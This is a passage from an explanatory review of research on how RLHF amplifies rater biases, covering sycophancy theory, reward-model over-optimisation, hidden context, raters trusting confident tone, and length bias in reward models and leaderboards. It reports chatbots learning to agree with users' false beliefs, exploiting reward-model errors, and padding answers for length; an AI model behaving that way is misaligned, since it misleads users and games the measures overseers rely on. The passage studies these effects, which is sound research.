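| 20% | 1.00 | 40% | 65% | 83% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 22% | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 3% | 7% | 17% | 60% |

Raising β can make up for random error. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the hedged answer, and the starting model gives it half the time. With clean labels and β = 1, training raises that share to 90%. With 20% of labels swapped at random, the share reaches only 74%, but setting β to 2 brings it back to 89%. If raters prefer the answer because of a shared bias, however, raising β makes the chatbot worse. The developer can't tell which situation applies from the preference data alone.

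### What makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues turn this reweighting into a general theorem. Let g be any property of an answer, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. For a given prompt,

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(β · r), are both computed over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average exp(β · r) than the rest. For the confident wrong answers at β = 1, the covariance is 0.275 and Z is 1.344, so their share rises by 0.275 / 1.344 ≈ 0.20, from 20% to 40%.

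For a yes-or-no property, the covariance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share before training. From this, Shapira and colleagues infer that a starting model with firm knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic, because it almost never agrees with the false belief before training. This is true only at moderate pressure. In the bottom row of the table, a behaviour with a 1% share grows to 60% at β = 5.

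When β is small, the direction of change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward, but when β is large, a few very high scores can determine it. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2, because the few corrections that score 3 now make up most of the model's answers. A few very well-written falsehoods could raise the share of false answers in the same way.

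Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula. The change in the average of g is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Here only the ranking counts. If 20% of answers are confident and wrong, and they always outscore the correct ones, best-of-4 returns a wrong answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time. It makes no difference whether their lead is 1 or 0.01. Leaving ties aside, this formula is exact for best-of-N.

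### When raters' bias becomes a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to what they call mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, then average over pairs drawn from the starting model. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing minus the mean reward for correcting. When the average is positive, training at low optimization pressure makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

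Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09 because the tenth pair's large negative value outweighs the small positive values of the other nine. If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreement is guaranteed a higher mean reward only when the average log-odds exceed a margin that depends on the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

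Other researchers have found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because an agreeing answer feels kinder or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief. Raters would share the user's mistake most often if they had written the prompt themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that chatbots become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they did not test this.

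#### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the lean, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user disputed the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

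On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer. On the other prompts the corrections scored higher, so these reward models did not reward agreement in general.

The researchers then tested whether this measurement predicted the effect of optimisation. They sorted the prompts by which kind of answer the reward favoured and ran best-of-N on a separate chatbot. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. The same chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

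The 30 to 40% may partly reflect a preference for style. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models that outsiders can't test.

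#### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making the chatbot agree with false beliefs more often. It subtracts an amount λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with one:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and all have a lead of 1, λ is 1 at any β, which removes the lead and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 20%. If the corrections have the higher average, λ is 0 and the reward does not change.

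This penalty keeps the trained chatbot from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model does, while keeping it as close as that allows to the ordinary result of RLHF. It should therefore disturb the other things the chatbot learned as little as possible. It does not make the chatbot less sycophantic than the starting model.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector that recognises agreement and has to know which prompts contain false beliefs. Both are difficult when a user only hints at a belief or an answer endorses it by omission. Training against an unreliable detector may also teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses. Because a separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not train a chatbot with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who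 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar penalty.

Their theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It leaves out the mistakes that a reward model adds to those of the raters.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model trained on limited data makes mistakes of its own, and a chatbot trained to score higher on it will tend to exploit them. Past some point the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

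Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

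The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the smaller reward model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

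For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results with N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point only had an effect like that of stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

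#### Why the gold score falls

Simple random error does not explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. On average, half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. Answers that score 4 points above average are really 2 points above on average, and those that score 8 points above are really 4 points above. High-scoring answers are not as good as their scores suggest, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

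Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the preference data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its examples, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The effect of training also depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when errors are light-tailed, meaning that they quickly become rarer as they get larger, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model allows ever better answers. When errors are heavy-tailed, enormous mistakes remain possible often enough to matter, and a chatbot can earn unlimited reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the heavy-tailed result is mainly a warning about future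 sources of reward.

#### What later work has added

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a developer can reach grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

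Their mathematical model explains the pattern and also reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. In it, the possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows from the starting model. Once data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The model also implies that K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

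For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well as growth with √(log M), so the exact form of the curve is less certain than that it flattens. The researchers used best-of-N and an idealised version of RLHF that reweights a fixed set of answers, without training a chatbot or using human ratings. They cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

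Both sets of experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, so neither can detect a bias in the raters that the model replaces. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If the gold model had given higher scores to confident wrong answers, its scores would have risen as the chatbot gave more of them. The curve would have looked like progress, though accuracy might have peaked much earlier.

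Developers can limit over-optimisation with online RLHF, in which they collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes. Under simplified assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into k rounds adds b · d · log(k) to the final gold score. The new comparisons teach the reward model about answers it had not seen, but they don't remove a bias that raters share, because the new raters are likely to have it too.

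### When raters differ for hidden reasons

Raters sometimes disagree without random error or bias, because their choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context and, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a reward model learns when it is present.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the grant.

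Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer that leaves out the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 units from one that mentions it. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit, 2 units against 0.8. But each comparison records only which answer a user preferred, not how much they benefited, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of the time and gets a reward lead of 1.39. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, the trained chatbot does so 20% of the time at β = 1 and 1.5% of the time at β = 3.

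Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from comparisons of random pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an answer's average chance of beating the others. This ranking can contradict the preference of most raters. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers best, then medium ones, then long ones, while 40% like medium best, then long, then short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the long one every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium answer above the short one, although most raters prefer the short one.

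This may be a sensible compromise, but the result depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the long answer, the short one would have won. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range can reveal that raters judged similar answers by different standards. The HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and the method detected this difference without labels showing which comparisons were which. Many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests) work by setting those two goals against each other. When the researchers scored answers with a wide range more cautiously,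 the reward model gave jailbroken answers the higher score much less often.

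## Do raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy?

Raters often mistake a confident tone for accuracy, at least when they can't quickly check the answer. In the most direct experiment, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the assertive answers seem to have contained more. The paper also reports a study of how much factual errors affect raters' overall scores.

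### How much factual errors count

For that first study, the researchers gave four chatbots news articles to summarise, product specifications to turn into Amazon descriptions, and "how to" questions from WikiHow. They also included the human-written text that came with each prompt. One group of crowdworkers checked the answers for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The two groups made 4,440 annotations of 900 answers, including quality checks.

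The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in less than 1% of answers, so the study can't show whether raters care about them.

The low weight on factual errors doesn't prove that raters forgive them. The regression could only use the errors that the first group had marked, and that group agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a measure that corrects for chance). Unreliable marks make any effect look smaller than it is. Raters in the second group also couldn't penalise errors they hadn't noticed. Whether they forgave errors or missed them, a reward model trained on their scores would learn little about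 accuracy.

To test whether raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two answers with the same chatbot's answer to a different prompt. For example, a question about making gin might be followed by instructions for descaling a kettle. The swap makes the answer useless but no less accurate, and raters had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers.

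But raters also marked misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. They didn't make this mistake with repetition or refusals, which are easy to see. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each quality. A confident tone could similarly improve the first impression, leading raters to report fewer errors.

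### Changing the tone

The second experiment tested this directly. For some prompts, the researchers told the chatbots to answer assertively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Other prompts had no added instruction. Crowdworkers saw only the answers, 1,500 in all, and made 7,200 annotations. A separate group confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone and language as intended.

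Telling a chatbot to sound uncertain may change what it claims as well as how it words the claim. The researchers therefore checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left out answers that crowdworkers had marked as refusals, because the instruction to sound uncertain had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong | First rate as a share of the second |
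|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

In answers written without added instructions, crowdworkers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers in assertive answers, but more than half as many in cautious ones. Complex language made little difference. The pattern also appeared when the researchers grouped answers by their rated assertiveness instead of by the instructions used to produce them.

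Individual raters probably noticed more errors than the table shows, because the researchers seem to have used the majority verdict of four raters and counted a two-two split as half an error. Suppose each rater independently notices a real error 30% of the time. At least three of the four will notice it 8% of the time, and exactly two will notice it 26% of the time. Counting those splits as half gives a combined rate of about 22%, close to the 21% in the table. On the same assumptions, individual raters would have noticed about 18% of the errors in assertive answers and 55% of those in cautious ones.

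Calculations that assume raters err at random therefore leave out a drawback of majority voting. When most raters overlook a mistake, the vote discards the judgement of the one person who checked the claim.

### Weak points in the experiment

The researchers did the expert ratings themselves. They had written the hidden instructions, could probably recognise the resulting tone, and expected crowdworkers to trust assertive answers too much. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

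They also found few errors. Their percentages imply about 14 wrong answers among 57 assertive ones and 6 among 48 cautious ones, too few to be sure that the assertive answers were less accurate. The main conclusion requires only that they were not much *more* accurate, since crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. If the prompts were divided evenly, crowdworkers marked errors in only six or seven of about 300 assertive answers and about 16 of some 230 cautious ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

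Cautious answers also differed in content, tending to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. When one chatbot had to be cautious about sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about the drink and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could dislike that answer for reasons other than its tone.

The best-known result from Hosking and colleagues' study is a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. They point out that the direction is unclear, because raters may prefer assertive answers or good answers may seem more assertive. The form also asked raters for a single mark on how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was. Good answers are often persuasive, so some of the correlation may come from the form's wording.

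A chatbot can evidently also match a rival's quality score while sounding less assertive. When quality scores were equal, raters judged the answers of Cohere's chatbot Command 52B less assertive than those of Meta's Llama 2 13B.

All the chatbots date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes that a layperson would notice, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot, whatever the tone.

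### Hedging and plain statements

Raters could favour confident answers because they like emphatic wording or because they dislike hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for both tendencies in four public preference datasets. They searched the chosen and rejected texts for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure".

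Raters seem to have disliked hedging without rewarding emphasis. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. When the researchers compared the texts in pairs, plain statements did slightly better than emphatic ones, and hedged texts did worse than both.

The dislike of hedging was small on average. Assuming equal numbers of texts were chosen and rejected, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time, which gives the other text a score lead of about 0.12. A lead that small changes a chatbot's answers only slightly unless the optimisation pressure is high. The effect may be stronger on particular questions, though.

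It's also unclear how much of this is bias. Counting words doesn't show whether a hedge was justified, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so its choices may not reflect human judgement. But reward models also score hedged answers lower in more controlled tests, such as those in *One Bias After Another* (2026), which added expressions of uncertainty to otherwise unchanged answers.

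Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to hedges when they can't judge the answer. Twenty-five people imagined asking an AI agent called Marvin about obscure capital cities. They saw only the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after an emphatic opening and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

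They also relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. People therefore trust a chatbot that leaves out hedges about as much as one that claims to be certain. The wrong answer about knuckle-cracking is worded this plainly.

### Longer explanations

Readers can also take an explanation as a sign that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and others judged trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions of varied difficulty, and the chatbots answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

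With ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a person judged a randomly chosen right answer more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The chatbots' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the chatbot too much.

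In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the chatbot. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them recognise correct answers. They scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Both scores were low partly because the study paired each level of confidence with both right and wrong answers, so judging by tone would help little. But this can't explain why the additional reasons didn't help. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue.

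Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not reliably better judges of the answers. When people overruled the chatbot on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot had been right on 39% of those questions.

### Medical advice and computer code

Research on medical advice shows that lay readers easily miss inaccuracy, but gives less evidence that tone is the cause. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from patients on a website where doctors reply and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy. The rest made up the low-accuracy group, which includes answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe".

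The researchers then showed online participants answers from doctors, along with accurate and low-accuracy answers from AI. In one experiment, 98 people guessed the source of each answer and were right about half the time, which is about what chance would produce. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow potentially harmful advice from the low-accuracy answers.

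The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty, but participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand, rating them above 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the doctors' answers. The researchers did not measure how confident the answers sounded, and some AI answers were openly hedged. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the model replied that it might help but wasn't guaranteed to, while the doctor replied "No" and explained why. Readers may therefore trust a poor answer because it is clear, even if it doesn't sound certain.

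Programmers have more ways to check an answer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of answers to 12 people with programming experience. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. In each pair, one answer came from the free version of ChatGPT and the other from a person. Participants could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it.

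Raters preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Checking the answers evidently helped, but raters still missed incorrect answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. If participants had chosen without regard to accuracy, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. The sample was also small, with only 56 rated pairs.

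When asked why they had missed mistakes, seven of the 12 participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with a topic was not significantly linked to missing mistakes. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used tentative words about 10% less often than people did, but it did not use significantly more words of certainty. The difference in the preference datasets was also a lack of hedging.

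### Why raters go by tone

A rater picks up an answer's tone just by reading it, but checking its facts takes much longer. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check factual claims using Google or Wikipedia, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt, which might be a whole news article, and look for several kinds of error in both answers.

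Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 hours assessing 517 ChatGPT answers, or 25 minutes each, including the time spent agreeing on categories of error. At £13 an hour, assessing two answers that carefully would cost nearly £11, about 18 times what Hosking and colleagues paid. Programming answers probably take longer to check than most, but even a few minutes per claim would be expensive when a developer needs tens of thousands of comparisons.

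Tone can also be a sensible guide to accuracy. A colleague who knows the way to the station usually gives directions without hesitating, while one who doesn't usually hedges. People who are often confidently wrong may lose their listeners' trust, which gives speakers a reason to be careful.

A chatbot's confident tone was also some evidence of accuracy, at least in 2023. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to say how certain they were about multiple-choice questions, confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind, from two models whose mistakes are independent, and exactly one answer is right. A rater with three minutes and no knowledge of the subject would be right 71% of the time by always picking the confident answer, compared with 50% by guessing.

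Judging accuracy by tone fails when something other than knowledge determines the tone, as the hidden instructions did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. It also leads raters to make the same errors, because everyone who reads a confident wrong answer gets the same misleading cue.

### When raters do better

People can learn how far to trust a chatbot's tone if they find out whether its answers were right. In a longer version of the capital-cities game, Zhou and colleagues gave people 50 questions, told them the result after each one, and awarded points for relying on Marvin only when it was correct. When Marvin's confidence always matched its accuracy, players learned within about 20 rounds to trust nearly every confident answer and almost no hedged ones. They made the right decision 97% of the time over the whole game.

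A few confident mistakes early on made players' later decisions worse. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. Marvin's tone was reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but players made the right decision only 86% of the time. When Marvin had instead been too modest early on, players recovered fully and made the right decision 98% of the time. Each version had 25 players. The researchers removed the worst-performing fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

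Steyvers and colleagues found a similar benefit without training people. When they analysed only the cases in which a chatbot's wording happened to match its internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both results suggest that people interpret hedges sensibly when the hedges are informative. But preference raters usually don't learn whether the answer they chose was true, so they have little chance to correct how much they trust tone.

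Raters who check sources one claim at a time can agree well. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the researchers used the web to check 109 claims from English biographies written by a language model. They gave the same verdict on 88.1% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.734. Raters who agree on 73% of ordinary comparisons have a kappa of about 0.46. But two motivated colleagues checking short factual claims had an easier job than crowdworkers judging whole answers.

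Evidence and extra time don't guarantee a good judgement either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanation. When people with this help were wrong, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only 0.099. This may partly reflect people spending longer on harder claims, but it gives little reason to expect that slowing raters down would be enough to improve their ratings.

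Telling raters what to look for changes their scores. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters who checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of raters who had seen no checklist. A checklist can make raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it doesn't ensure that they find them. In the second experiment, crowdworkers with a checklist and instructions to use Google reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

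## Why do longer and more heavily formatted answers win?

Longer answers win partly because they contain more information and partly because people, reward models and AI judges take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues showed this second effect in people in their trust experiments. Headings, bullet points and emoji seem to help too, though there is less evidence on formatting.

### How much of RLHF is length?

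Researchers noticed early that chatbots become wordier after RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to general questions.
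- Stack has pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The researchers used 100,000 pairs on technical subjects.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human choices. A language model wrote both replies under different instructions, for example to be unhelpful in the one that counts as rejected.

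| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
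| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Answers grew longer on all three datasets, and on WebGPT their length more than doubled.

To separate the effect of length from everything else, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Suppose that 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. If the chatbot moves from writing only 100-token answers to writing only 200-token answers, its average reward rises by 1, and all of that gain comes from length because the reward within each group has not changed.

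On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from higher rewards within the groups, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length before training, so the chatbot had little room to gain reward by writing more.

The 2% figure is not very reliable, because hardly any of the WebGPT answers written after training were as short as those written before. Few groups therefore contained enough of both to compare. The researchers repeated the test with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the answers shorter. The share of the gain that did not come from length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two.

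### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for coming close to a target length, regardless of what the answer said. The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The resulting chatbot still beat the starting model about as often as one trained with ordinary RLHF did. It won 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF, and 64% on RLCD, compared with 63%. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

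The researchers judged these wins using AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI's models, rather than people. They warn that these raters may themselves be biased towards longer answers. If so, the test shows only that two ways of making a chatbot wordier improve its results with such raters, not that people would have found either chatbot better.

The simulated raters did not reward length alone, though. The researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The chatbot trained to write more averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The pattern was the same on RLCD.

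Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the difference. A chatbot can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the starting model wouldn't write such repetitive text, so the penalty for it is large. Describing things more fully also adds length, with a smaller penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, the answers grew to over 160 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and won only 53% and 51% of the time. On Stack, removing it made almost no difference.

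Rewarding length may therefore have made the answers more informative by accident. The reward models were supposed to learn what makes an answer good, but they did no better than a word count.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

The data showed only a slight preference for longer answers. In WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets for which people compared answers specifically for the dataset, they preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score lead of 0.23. Yet when the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, so length could account for roughly half of the variation in scores.

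The 55.7% is how often the longer answer wins, while the correlation measures how consistently the score follows length. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win slightly more often would rank every set of answers by length, so its correlation would be close to 1 even though its scores hardly differed. The consistency is what matters for the chatbot, because strong optimisation amplifies even a small difference in score.

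Singhal and colleagues traced the correlation to how reward models learn. Throughout training, they recorded how confidently the model separated the two answers in each pair. On most pairs it stayed close to undecided. Where it did become confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, including in nearly all the pairs it got confidently wrong. Accuracy and clarity seem to have been hard to learn from the comparisons, while length was easy.

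The researchers balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length, then trained new reward models. On both WebGPT and Stack, the new models' scores no longer correlated with length. The WebGPT model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing about what raters preferred, though some of the drop may come from having less data. The Stack model still predicted the preferred answer 61.9% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn about qualities other than length if the data shows them clearly enough.

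On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The model may have learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as detail, and balancing by length does not remove that.

These findings all concern small models from 2023, and only one of the datasets records people's direct comparisons. But other reward models also favor longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, gave ten widely used reward models three versions of GPT-4's answers, written to be concise, normal or detailed. On average, the concise answers scored 1.2, the normal ones 3.2 and the detailed ones 4.1. In 14 public preference datasets, some of them synthetic, the chosen answers were also generally longer than the rejected ones. Developers have since built reward models that discount length and added length penalties to training.

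### Leaderboards that reward length

Length causes the same trouble when people rank finished chatbots. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, gives a chatbot 805 prompts and scores it by how often a version of GPT-4 prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The test's developers originally did not correct for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers because people showed similar biases in the data they had examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, chatbot makers could exploit this bias much further than they probably could have with human judges.

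Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a simple instruction about how much detail to give can change a model's win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, it won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

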